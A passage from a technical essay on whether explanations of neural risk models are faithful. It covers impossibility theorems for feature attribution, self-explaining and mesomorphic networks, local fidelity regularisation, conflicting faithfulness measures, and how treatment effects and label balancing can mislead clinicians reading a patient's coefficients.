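In experiments on image networks, the larger learning rate kept accuracy competitive and added almost no training time, whereas explicitly penalising curvature made training take about four times as long. The benefit often did not extend to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights, which behave differently from gradients.

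Curvature at a patient's present values is also a local quantity, which limits its use for a risk model. On the flat part of the cliff function, the log-odds have zero slope and zero curvature. Low curvature guarantees a small linearity error only if it stays low all the way from those values to the new ones.

### Finding the best short list for a fixed network

A hospital that cannot retrain the network can only choose which few coefficients to display. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) studied how good a list of at most k coefficients can be. Their framework requires every feature to be +1 or −1, so measurements must first be divided into bands. The network's output f lies between −1 and 1, and an explanation w must reproduce it exactly at the case x being explained, so that w·x = f(x). They call this condition anchoring. They judge an explanation by its relevance error, the average of ¼(f(z)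 − f(x))² over random cases z for which w·z equals w·x.

This is close to sufficiency, because unless coefficients cancel, w·z equals w·x only when z matches x on all the listed features. For a classifier, the relevance error is then the probability that the class changes even though the listed features stay the same.

Koriche and colleagues proved that finding the list with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for ReLU networks. Problems in this class involve searching through many candidates and counting over many cases for each one. With 47 features, there are about 1.5 million ways to choose five, and for each choice the other 42 features have about 4.4 trillion combinations of values. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be easier, but an efficient method that finds the best list for every network is unlikely to exist.

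Neighbourhood fidelity is much easier to estimate, because a random sample of neighbours is enough. Koriche and colleagues call the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over a neighbourhood the fidelity error. In their neighbourhoods, each feature flips independently with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood. For an anchored explanation with at most k coefficients, they proved that

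relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error.

The proof is short. A neighbour keeps all of the listed values with probability at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). For such neighbours w·z equals f(x), so the relevance error is the fidelity error restricted to them, or to them and any others for which the coefficients cancel. The average error over part of the neighbourhood is at most the average over the whole neighbourhood divided by that part's share of it.

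With k = 5 and σ = 0, every feature flips half the time and the factor is 2⁵ = 32. At σ = 2, a feature flips 12% of the time and the factor is 1.135⁵, or about 1.9. If an explanation of a classifier has a fidelity error of 0.02, the bound at σ = 0 allows the class to change in up to 64% of the cases that share the listed values, which is too weak to be useful. At σ = 2, it allows up to 3.8%. But the guarantee at σ = 2 covers smaller changes, since on average only five or six of the 47 features flip.

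The factor shrinks as k falls, but for a network that is already trained, the fidelity error usually grows as the list gets shorter. When Koriche and colleagues varied k from 1 to 8 on four datasets, the relevance error of their explanations fell steadily as they allowed more coefficients.

### A comparison with LIME

The same researchers compared their two methods with LIME on 16 tabular datasets, explaining ten cases from each with five coefficients at σ = 1. One method searches for the exact minimum of the fidelity error on the sampled neighbours, and the other approximates it by repeated gradient steps. With a two-minute limit, the exact search proved its answer optimal for every case with up to 69 binary features, but for only two of the 60 cases with 149 or more. The approximate method never took more than about 0.14 seconds and gave almost the same errors.

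LIME often had a lower fidelity error, partly because it does not have to match the network's prediction at the case being explained, and it never did so in the 160 cases. But its relevance error was higher than that of the exact search on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. For heart disease, LIME and the exact search had almost identical fidelity errors on new neighbours (0.161 and 0.162), but their relevance errors were 0.124 and 0.070. Two explanations can therefore predict the network's output equally well across a neighbourhood but differ in how well their features determine the prediction.

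The averages cover ten cases per dataset, and results vary widely between cases, but the direction is consistent. The neighbourhoods are a more serious weakness. Koriche and colleagues divided most numerical measurements into four bands, each with its own feature, and flipped these features independently. At σ = 1, this leaves a measurement in exactly one band only about 40% of the time. Otherwise, the network's input describes a patient whose lactate, for example, is in more than one band or in none. The measured errors therefore come largely from inputs that cannot occur. The researchers list an extension to whole attributes as future work.

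### What attributions cannot reveal

Expected gradients average slopes along the lines from the patient to other patients, so they would detect the cliff, the rise between 0.45 and 0.55. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods of this kind lose information about the patient's immediate surroundings.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a reference group. Linearity means that when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of the other features.

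Suppose half of the reference group for the cliff function has x = 0 and half has x = 1, so that the average log-odds are 0. At x = 0 the log-odds are −3, and because there is only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to be −3. We can change the function near x = 0, without changing its value at 0, so that a small increase in x either raises or lowers the log-odds. The predictions for the reference group stay the same, so the attribution is −3 in every version and doesn't show whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the risk.

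Bilodeau and colleagues extended this argument to many features. For any behaviour near the patient and any number, a sufficiently flexible class of networks contains one that behaves that way and for which the feature's attribution equals that number. Suppose a user applies a rule to the attribution to decide whether raising the feature increases the output. Over all networks in the class, the rule's worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which is no better than guessing.

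A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out attributions working well on the networks produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and tested whether the methods could identify the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

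These results favour the gradient for questions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the gradient can show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, whereas complete and linear methods can fail even then. How small the change must be depends on the network. For the cliff at x = 0, any increase below 0.45 is small enough.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives a different impossibility result, for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. For example, if the risk a network predicts rises only when lactate and bilirubin are both high, the effect belongs to the pair, and no way of splitting it between the two would show a clinician that both are necessary.

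The theorems still allow the question to be answered by running the network again. For the cliff, the predicted risk is 4.7% at x = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and 95.3% at x = 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so six runs reveal a jump that the gradient at either end does not show. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough random queries will detect a feature's effect with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

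The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In one example with ten features, detecting an effect with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 runs. Sparsity can make this kind of check feasible only if it is global. If training has removed all but three features from the network, 125 runs cover every combination of five values for each. With 20 features there are about 95 trillion combinations, and a sparse gradient for one patient does not reduce that number.

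## Can a network produce its own faithful coefficients?

The explanations discussed so far come from a finished network, which software differentiates or approximates with a line. A coefficient-generating network instead outputs a set of coefficients for each patient and predicts with them:

f(x) = w₀(x) + Σⱼ wⱼ(x)·xⱼ.

In a risk model, f(x) is the log-odds. A neural network computes the intercept w₀(x) and the coefficients wⱼ(x) from the patient's features. The intercept and the contributions wⱼ(x)·xⱼ add up to exactly the log-odds behind the displayed risk. Since the network predicts with these coefficients, they can seem faithful by construction. *ECG-IMN* (2026), which adapts one such design to electrocardiograms, describes the original tabular version as yielding "faithful local explanations".

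The formula alone guarantees very little, because any network can be written this way. Even if all the coefficients are zero, w₀(x) can be any function of the features, so the explanation may list no features when the prediction depends on all of them.

### Coefficients are not effects

Differentiating the formula with respect to feature k gives

∂ₖf(x) = wₖ(x) + ∂ₖw₀(x) + Σⱼ xⱼ·∂ₖwⱼ(x).

The first term is the coefficient the software displays. The other terms arise because changing feature k can also change the intercept and all of the coefficients, including the coefficient of feature k.

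Suppose a network computes the log-odds as −3 + (0.5 − 0.3·U)·L, where L and U are lactate and urine output in standard deviations from the mean. For a patient with L = 2 and U = −1, lactate has a coefficient of 0.8 and urine output has none. The 0.8 is lactate's actual effect, because lactate's coefficient does not depend on lactate. But urine output also has an effect, −0.3 × 2 = −0.6, because it changes lactate's coefficient, and the list of coefficients omits this effect.

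A designer can close this gap by keeping the intercept and coefficients nearly constant around each patient, or by letting them depend only on features that the list does not claim to explain. Several designers have tried one of these approaches, and some have tried neither.

### From self-explaining to mesomorphic networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, recognised the problem from the start. They wrote that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. For coefficients on the raw features, their remedy adds to the training loss a multiple of

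‖∇f(x) − w(x)‖,

which is the size of the gap. This is the pointwise error defined earlier, used as a penalty. It makes the gap smaller at the training cases but need not remove it. The penalty also does nothing to shorten a list. Their explanations of images are short because the network first condenses the pixels into a handful of learned concepts, and the coefficients apply to those.

Yoshikawa and Iwata (2020), in *Neural Generators of Sparse Local Linear Models*, directly limited the number of features in each explanation. Their network generates a coefficient for every feature, and a gate then keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. On a two-class version of the handwritten digits, the method reached 99.4% accuracy with a single pixel per image (K = 1). The lasso reached 52.3% with one pixel, and an ordinary deep network reached 99.2%.

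One pixel cannot contain much information about a digit. The generator sees the whole image, so it can recognise the class first, then choose any pixel that is not blank and give it a coefficient with the right sign. The explanation is as short as possible, but it may reveal almost nothing about what the network relied on.

Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, gave each feature a gate with a value between 0 and 1. A second network computes a number μⱼ(x) for each feature, and the gate's value is

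max(0, min(1, ½ + μⱼ(x))),

with random noise added during training. One penalty limits the expected number of open gates, and another encourages similar patients to have similar gates. In the linear version, a feature's coefficient is a fixed weight multiplied by its gate. Yang and colleagues found that most gates settle at 0 or 1, where a small enough change in the patient's features does not move them. The coefficients then equal the gradient. The gap reappears wherever a gate is opening or closing, and the output can change steeply there.

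The linear version is also worse at finding the relevant features. On four synthetic classification tasks with non-linear rules, its F1 score ranged from 0.33 to 0.95. (F1 is high only if most listed features are relevant and the list includes most relevant features.) A version with a non-linear predictor behind the gates scored 0.86 to 0.98, but it provides no coefficients.

Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, closed the gap by design. They divide the features into explanatory features x and contextual features c, and let the coefficients depend only on the context:

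log-odds = Σⱼ βⱼ(c)·xⱼ.

A final layer shrinks the coefficients as the lasso does, so many are exactly zero. When the context is fixed, the log-odds are linear in x, so the coefficients are the exact effects of the explanatory features for changes of any size.

In their example of Beijing house prices, location is the context, and having a lift affects the price only outside the inner city. A hospital could use age and diagnosis as context and laboratory values as explanatory features. The list of coefficients would then not show the effect of age. Each laboratory value would also have one slope for patients of the same age and diagnosis, so the model could not represent the danger of both low and high potassium unless the hospital added a feature such as the distance from the normal range.

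*Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2023) returned to coefficients that depend on all the features. It calls its networks mesomorphic because they are deep but also linear for each case. An L1 penalty on the generated coefficients, including the intercept, encourages explanations that use few features, but no term penalises the gap.

Kadra and colleagues argued that the coefficients describe a case's neighbourhood anyway, and tested this on a toy problem with two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons. The network classified every point correctly. When they applied the coefficients generated for one point to its ten nearest neighbours from each class, accuracy averaged 84%, falling to 77% with 200 neighbours. Guessing would give 50%, so the coefficients contain some information about the neighbourhood, but they misclassify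 about one in six of even the closest points.

### A perfect prediction with the wrong coefficients

Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, showed with a simple example how wrong the coefficients can be. Let the outcome be y = x₁ + 3x₂. A mesomorphic network can predict it perfectly with

w₁(x) = (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ and w₂(x) = 0,

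as long as x₁ is not zero. At the point (2, 4), the coefficients are (7, 0) and the prediction is 7 × 2 = 14, which is correct. A reader would expect an increase of 1 in x₁ to add 7 to the output and an increase in x₂ to add nothing. The gradient formula gives the actual effects. Near this point, w₁ falls by 3 per unit of x₁ and rises by 1.5 per unit of x₂, so the effects are 7 − 2 × 3 = 1 and 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3. The network has learned the right function, and only its list is wrong.

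Hammer and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty pushes networks towards such solutions. At this point, however, the penalty favours a different wrong answer, (0, 3.5), which also predicts 14 and has an L1 size of only 3.5. The true coefficients (1, 3) have a size of 4, so the penalty favours them over (7, 0), which has a size of 7.

More generally, the cheapest way to output a value y exactly is to put all of it on the feature with the largest absolute value, or on the intercept if no feature exceeds 1. The cost is then

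|y| / max(1, |x₁|, …, |x_d|).

With standardised features, the penalty therefore favours listing the patient's most unusual measurement, whether or not the prediction depends on it. For a patient within one standard deviation of the mean on every measurement, it favours an empty list. A real network will not follow this rule exactly, because it has to fit many patients with one set of parameters, but the penalty still pushes it in this direction.

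### Local fidelity regularisation

Hammer and colleagues considered penalising the squared gap between the coefficients and the gradient, much as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had done. They decided against it because the gradient of a flexible network can fluctuate over tiny distances, and because the penalty requires double backpropagation. Their alternative, local fidelity regularisation, checks whether the coefficients generated for one case also work for cases nearby. For each training case x, the procedure is:

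1. Generate the intercept and coefficients at x.
2. Pick a neighbouring case x′ of the same class, or with a similar outcome if the outcome is a number.
3. Create a synthetic case x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), with α drawn at random between 0 and 1.
4. Run the whole network on x̃, which generates new coefficients there, to get f(x̃).
5. Predict the output at x̃ again, this time with the old coefficients: w₀(x) + Σⱼ wⱼ(x)·x̃ⱼ.
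6. Do this for K synthetic cases and average the squared differences between the two predictions.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the L1 penalty plus γ times this average. In the example, for the synthetic case (3, 4), the network outputs 15 but the coefficients (7, 0) predict 21, which adds the squared difference of 36 to the sum being averaged, while the true coefficients add nothing. This is similar to the ExpO method of Plumb and colleagues, except that the network generates the linear model itself, whereas ExpO fits one to sampled outputs.

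Step 2 has a weakness when outcomes are numerical. If x′ had exactly the same outcome as x, as (5, 3) does in the example, an intercept of 14 with no coefficients would correctly predict every synthetic case between the two points. The penalty can therefore detect an empty list only because the neighbours' outcomes are similar rather than identical.

To choose γ, Hammer and colleagues averaged a measure of predictive performance with the ratio

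I(0) / (I(γ) + I(0)),

where I(γ) is the average squared difference on validation data after training with strength γ. In their experiments the chosen γ usually gave a ratio of 0.98 to 0.99, which means that the difference had fallen to 1% or 2% of its value without the penalty.

They first tested the method on 2,000 synthetic training cases with the outcome 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise. Each feature's effect depends on the value of the other, so the correct coefficients vary between cases. The table shows the results for one test case, with x₁ = −0.095 and x₂ = −0.333.

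| | True value | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Mean squared test error | 0.0100 (noise alone) | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Without the penalty, the network put almost the whole prediction into the intercept, as the L1 rule would suggest for a case with both features below 1. The L1 total here is about 0.60 for an empty list and 2.54 for the true coefficients. The two networks predict about equally well, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not notice the difference.

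This is one test case from one training run, and the failure was milder with a different type of generator. When Hammer and colleagues used TabResNet, a deeper network for tabular data, the effects were 0.488 and 0.702 without the penalty and 0.567 and 0.904 with it. The test error fell from 0.044 without the penalty to 0.024 with it.

Empty lists also turned up in a related design. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) used a large pretrained network to decide which training cases resemble a new one, then predicted with a sparse linear model suited to them. They also tested a faster variant that blends linear models fitted in advance. In that variant, all the coefficients for the predicted class were zero in 73% of synthetic cases and 44% of real ones, but the predictions for those cases still varied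 through the intercepts and the choice of models. Even for their main version, they warn that a zero coefficient does not mean that the whole system ignores the feature.

### The benchmark against LIME and SHAP

Hammer and colleagues ran a broader test on XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic datasets that Liu, Khandagale and colleagues introduced in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021). Because the data distribution is known, software can calculate the exact values that SHAP estimates.

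The table compares three measures on the two harder datasets, averaged over ten runs. Scaled infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output the coefficients predict and the actual change, divided by the variance of the input changes. Removal agreement, called "faithfulness" in the benchmark, compares the listed values with the change in output when each feature is absent. Shapley correlation compares the listed values with the exact SHAP values. LIME and SHAP explained an ordinary TabResNet, and both mesomorphic networks used TabResNet as the generator.

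| Data and measure | Random numbers | LIME | SHAP | Mesomorphic | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear: scaled infidelity (lower is better) | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Non-linear: removal agreement | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Non-linear: Shapley correlation | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Piecewise: scaled infidelity (lower is better) | 8.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
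| Piecewise: removal agreement | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Piecewise: Shapley correlation | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

The regularised network is far ahead only on scaled infidelity, a measure very close to the penalty it was trained on. The researchers also used the penalty's value to choose γ. Training for a property and then measuring it on new cases is legitimate, but the result shows only that the training worked, not that the coefficients are better in other senses. On the piecewise data, SHAP's advantage in removal agreement is larger than the 95% confidence intervals. The best independent evidence for the penalty is the Shapley correlation on the piecewise data, which the network was not trained for. The penalty raised it from 0.34 to 0.81, although LIME scored 0.82.

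The comparison also doesn't separate how good each method is from how easy its network is to explain, because the methods explained different networks. The penalty makes the network more nearly linear around each case, so its output is easier to describe with coefficients. Nobody has reported how LIME would do on the regularised network. The size of the advantage also depends on the type of network used as the generator. With three other types, the penalty lowered scaled infidelity on the piecewise data to between 2.3 and 3.6, about the level of LIME on the ordinary TabResNet.

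Some of the other scores are hard to interpret. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) defines the benchmark's removal measure as a correlation, so random numbers should score about 0, as they did when Kadra and colleagues used the benchmark. Hammer and colleagues report 0.56 and 0.65 for random numbers, and a score of 1.38 on a variant that retrains the network without each feature. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so they must have calculated these measures differently. *OpenXAI* (2022) cites research arguing that networks trained on the benchmark's data may not follow the rules that generated the data, in which case a faithful explanation could disagree with the supposedly correct one.

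Kadra and colleagues found a similar split in 2023 on the non-linear data, where their mesomorphic network and a version of SHAP each did best on the measure closest to what it computes. The network had the lowest infidelity of nine methods, 0.018 compared with 0.022 for the SHAP version, but its Shapley correlation was only 0.741, compared with 0.999 for the SHAP version.

### Predictive performance

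Hammer and colleagues also trained the networks on seven real datasets, chosen because standard methods do relatively poorly on them. The table gives the AUC on test data. CatBoost is a method based on decision trees.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabResNet | Mesomorphic | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| Software defects | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
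| Blood donation | 0.734 | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Credit card approval | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Christine | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.761 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.828 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| Fabert | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.787 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

The penalty improved the mesomorphic network on five of the seven datasets, so better coefficients did not generally reduce accuracy. But the table has no error margins, and the average gain is only 0.010. Logistic regression, whose coefficients have no gap, did about as well on average. On the two datasets with the most features, Christine and Fabert, validation selected a γ of 20, although a much weaker penalty gave better test results.

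### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

For y = x₁ + 3x₂, two reasonable measures can rank the same explanations differently. At (2, 4), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 12. The table treats each pair of numbers first as rates of change, then as a ranking of the features by how much removing each one matters. The errors are calculated assuming independent changes with a variance of 1.

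| Numbers listed for x₁ and x₂ | Squared error as rates of change | Ranking by removal |
|---|---|---|
| True effects (1, 3) | 0 | correct |
| Contributions (2, 12) | 82 | correct |
| Cheapest under the L1 penalty (0, 3.5) | 1.25 | correct |
| Hammer and colleagues' example (7, 0) | 45 | wrong |

A ranking measure cannot distinguish the first three rows. The squared error can, but it ranks the contributions last. They give the exact effect of removing each feature, which the squared error does not measure.

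Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make this argument in general. They sort eight measures by what they test: whether the numbers predict changes in the output, whether disturbing the listed features changes it, and whether the listed features are enough to maintain it. They prove that infidelity and two measures of the other kinds can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, these measures each test a different claim rather than imperfectly estimating a single quantity, and how the explanation will be used should determine which claim matters.

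In one of their examples, lenders in the United States must give people the principal reasons for refusing them credit, but the notice contains no coefficients, so a test of rates of change would be unsuitable. For the intensive-care list, infidelity is a suitable measure when a clinician wants to know how a change would affect the risk. If the clinician instead assumes that nothing outside the list mattered, sufficiency is the suitable measure.

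Like neighbourhood fidelity, infidelity depends on the size of the changes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced infidelity, proves that averaging an explanation over nearby points can lower its infidelity under certain assumptions, so the exact gradient does not necessarily score best.

Some disagreements arise because a measure works badly, not because the measures have different purposes. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) took correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between cases. Shuffling makes the explanations less faithful on any definition, but scores got steadily worse on only one of three measures. Another measure is how far the prediction moves when the k highest-ranked features change. On a real dataset, the explanation it ranked first depended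 on k, and with one kind of noise it ranked random numbers above a genuine explanation. In the benchmark of Hammer and colleagues, random numbers also had the best score on one measure for two of the three datasets.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but simply counting how many measures favor each explanation would give a broken measure the same weight as a sound one. It is better to check first that each measure detects explanations known to be wrong, and then to choose among those that pass based on what the list is meant to show.

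Explanation scores also have to be read alongside accuracy. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed the part of their system that adapts to each case, leaving one linear model for all cases, accuracy on ten datasets fell from 89.9% to 76.1%. Yet the simpler model scored higher on two of their explanation measures. Its score on one, which measures how consistently the predicted probability falls as supporting features are removed, was 0.61, compared with 0.53 for the full system.

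## What can a clinician infer from an explanation of a patient's risk?

Suppose the list for the invented intensive-care patient is faithful in every sense described so far, so the network's log-odds rise by 0.8 for each standard deviation of lactate over the whole relevant range, and the list omits nothing important. A clinician who sees "lactate +0.8" beside a 5% risk of death can then infer what the network would output for a different lactate value. The clinician might also use the number to judge how patients with lower lactate fare, or what would happen to this patient if treatment lowered the lactate, but the list's faithfulness does not justify either inference.

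### Three readings of one coefficient

If lactate were one standard deviation lower and every other input stayed the same, the network's log-odds would fall from −2.94 to −3.74, which is a risk of 2.3%. Anyone who can run the network can check this.

The second reading concerns real patients, so it also requires the network's risks to be correct. Even then, the coefficient compares patients who differ in lactate but match in everything else, and few such pairs exist. Suppose urine output is on average 0.4 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation that lactate is lower, because both depend on blood flow. If age is unrelated to lactate, a typical patient with lactate one standard deviation lower has log-odds lower by 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, which gives a risk of 1.9%. In a linear model that left out urine output, lactate's coefficient would have been about 1.0 instead of 0.8, although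 lactate's effect on the body would be the same.

For the third reading, suppose poor circulation causes both high lactate and death, and lactate itself does no harm. A filter that removed lactate from the blood without improving circulation would leave the patient's risk at 5%, but the network would output 2.3%. A drug that restored circulation might lower the risk a great deal, but the coefficient does not measure that effect.

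*FADO* (2026) distinguishes features that help predict an outcome from features that would change it if someone intervened on them, and gives examples of features that do only one of these. According to *CAS* (2026), a feature can predict well because it stands in for a cause, results from one, or marks the patients whom doctors chose to treat. Reading a coefficient as a treatment effect therefore requires several assumptions. The intervention must be well defined, and "lower the lactate" is not, because different treatments lower it in different ways. Treated and untreated patients must be comparable after accounting for the recorded features, and some patients of this kind must receive the treatment while others do not. Making the explanation more faithful does not make any of these assumptions more likely to hold.

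Sarpong and Commey collected causal misreadings from published papers. One is the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the listed amount. They say no standard method supports this claim without strong assumptions about how the data arose. That is too strict for an input gradient, because the claim is about the prediction. For small changes, it is the same as the first reading and needs no causal assumptions. It becomes a causal claim if "the prediction" is replaced with "the patient's risk".

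### Treatments hidden in the data

When a model's inputs include treatments, the coefficients in an explanation can make a helpful treatment look harmful. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of cardiovascular disease built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The difference is 0.35 in log-odds, so a faithful explanation would give the medication a coefficient of about +0.35. Stopping the medication for this reason would be a mistake, because doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and is missing from the model.

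A coefficient can also mislead when the model includes a consequence of the feature. In an analysis of covid deaths among more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so the coefficient for smoking left out some of smoking's harm. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but French policymakers nearly excluded smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

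A clinician could read a treatment's coefficient as a causal effect only if the other inputs accounted for every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and none of them were a consequence of the treatment. Developers usually choose inputs to improve prediction, so the inputs meet these conditions only by chance. A sparsity penalty could make the problem worse because it tends to drop a common cause when other features already carry most of its information, and the remaining coefficients then absorb that cause's effect.

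Leaving treatments out of the inputs does not remove their influence, because doctors treat patients in response to the measurements. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted models with a separate curve for each feature to three versions of the MIMIC intensive-care data. In all three versions, patients with blood sodium above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, the top of the normal range, after adjustment for the other recorded features. In the most recent version, patients with very high sodium were more likely to receive water and electrolytes. Risk also peaked at moderately raised creatinine levels and fell sharply at severely raised ones, where doctors used continuous dialysis more often.

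A network trained on these data could correctly learn that risk falls as sodium rises above 150. A faithful explanation for a patient in that range would then give sodium a negative coefficient. But the risk probably falls because such patients were treated, so a clinician who was reassured by the coefficient and withheld treatment would remove the cause of the lower risk. Similarly, a pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma because of the treatment they had received. Van Geloven and colleagues call such predictions risks "under current care".

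The sign of a coefficient can even change over a small range. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports curves for intensive-care mortality in which risk rises as systolic blood pressure approaches 175, 200 and 225, then drops a little just above each value, probably because doctors start or intensify treatment there. The coefficient for blood pressure could therefore be positive for a patient at 199 and negative for a patient at 201.

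Sometimes it is unclear whether a coefficient reflects a treatment's benefit or doctors' choice of whom to treat. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) reports that among deeply unconscious intensive-care patients, with a coma score below 8, 19% of the 6,493 on a breathing tube died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 without one. The difference in log-odds is −0.51. The tube may have saved lives, or doctors may have withheld it from patients they expected to die. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, notes that lactate may also reflect how ill a patient is, how the patient has responded to treatment, or which patients doctors chose to treat.

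### Units, and features nobody can change

A coefficient per standard deviation depends on which patients were used to calculate the standard deviation. If lactate has a standard deviation of 2 mmol/L in intensive care, a coefficient of 0.8 per standard deviation equals 0.4 per mmol/L. On a general ward with a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L, the same network would have a coefficient of 0.4 per standard deviation. A change of one standard deviation is also not always possible, since a lactate of 1.5 mmol/L cannot fall by 2 mmol/L.

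Standardising can also hide rare conditions. A yes/no feature that is true of 1% of patients has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so having the condition is a change of about ten standard deviations. If the effect is linear, a coefficient of 0.2 then means the condition adds about 2 to the log-odds, which would raise a 5% risk to 28%. On the invented patient's list, a coefficient of 0.2 would rank fourth, behind age, and a display limited to three features would omit the condition.

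Age is on the list although nobody can change it. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (XAI stands for explainable AI), give length of stay as another example. A long stay indicates a higher risk of deterioration but not what to do about it. They recommend that dashboards show only highly relevant features that clinicians can act on, with others as optional context. This would make the list more useful for choosing what to do, but less faithful. If age accounts for much of a prediction and the display omits it, a clinician may attribute the whole risk to lactate and urine output. A separate heading for features that clinicians can't act on would avoid this.

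### Balanced labels

The risk displayed beside the list can be wrong even when the coefficients are right. Deaths are usually much rarer than survivals, and developers often train on equal numbers of each, as Ross and colleagues did for sepsis. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of death are the odds in the whole population multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's features. Balancing sets the population odds to 1 and leaves the other factor alone, so for a well-fitted network

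real log-odds = stated log-odds + log(π/(1 − π)),

where π is the real mortality rate. Among the sepsis patients that Raghu and colleagues selected, π was 12.9%, which makes the correction −1.91.

| Risk stated by a network trained on balanced labels | Real risk at 12.9% mortality |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 12.9% |
| 80% | 37% |

(The correction for the sepsis network itself would be somewhat different, because Ross and colleagues trained on four-hour slices of data, and patients who died may have contributed more or fewer slices than survivors.)

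In practice the shift is close to what the formula predicts. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant. In the training data 19.2% were, for which the formula gives a correction of −1.44. After three kinds of balancing, the logistic regressions needed corrections of −1.32 to −1.50 on test patients, whereas models trained on the original data needed almost none. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 either way, so it did not reveal the shift. If doctors had used the balanced models to select patients for treatment at a risk of 30% or more, the result would have been worse than treating nobody, given the balance of harms and benefits that this threshold implies.

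The correction adds a constant to the log-odds, so it changes coefficients on the risk scale but not those in log-odds. For a patient with a stated risk of 50% and a real risk of 12.9%, lactate's log-odds coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to 20 percentage points per standard deviation at the stated risk but only 9 at the real risk.

A network trained with the 2017 gradient penalty may need more than a constant added to its log-odds, because the penalty also pulls predictions towards 50%. The usual remedy is to replace the log-odds z with a + b·z, fitting a and b to patients with known outcomes. This multiplies every coefficient by b. If b is 1.25, lactate's coefficient rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and a list that still shows 0.8 no longer describes the model that produced the displayed risk.

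### Matching the network and matching the data

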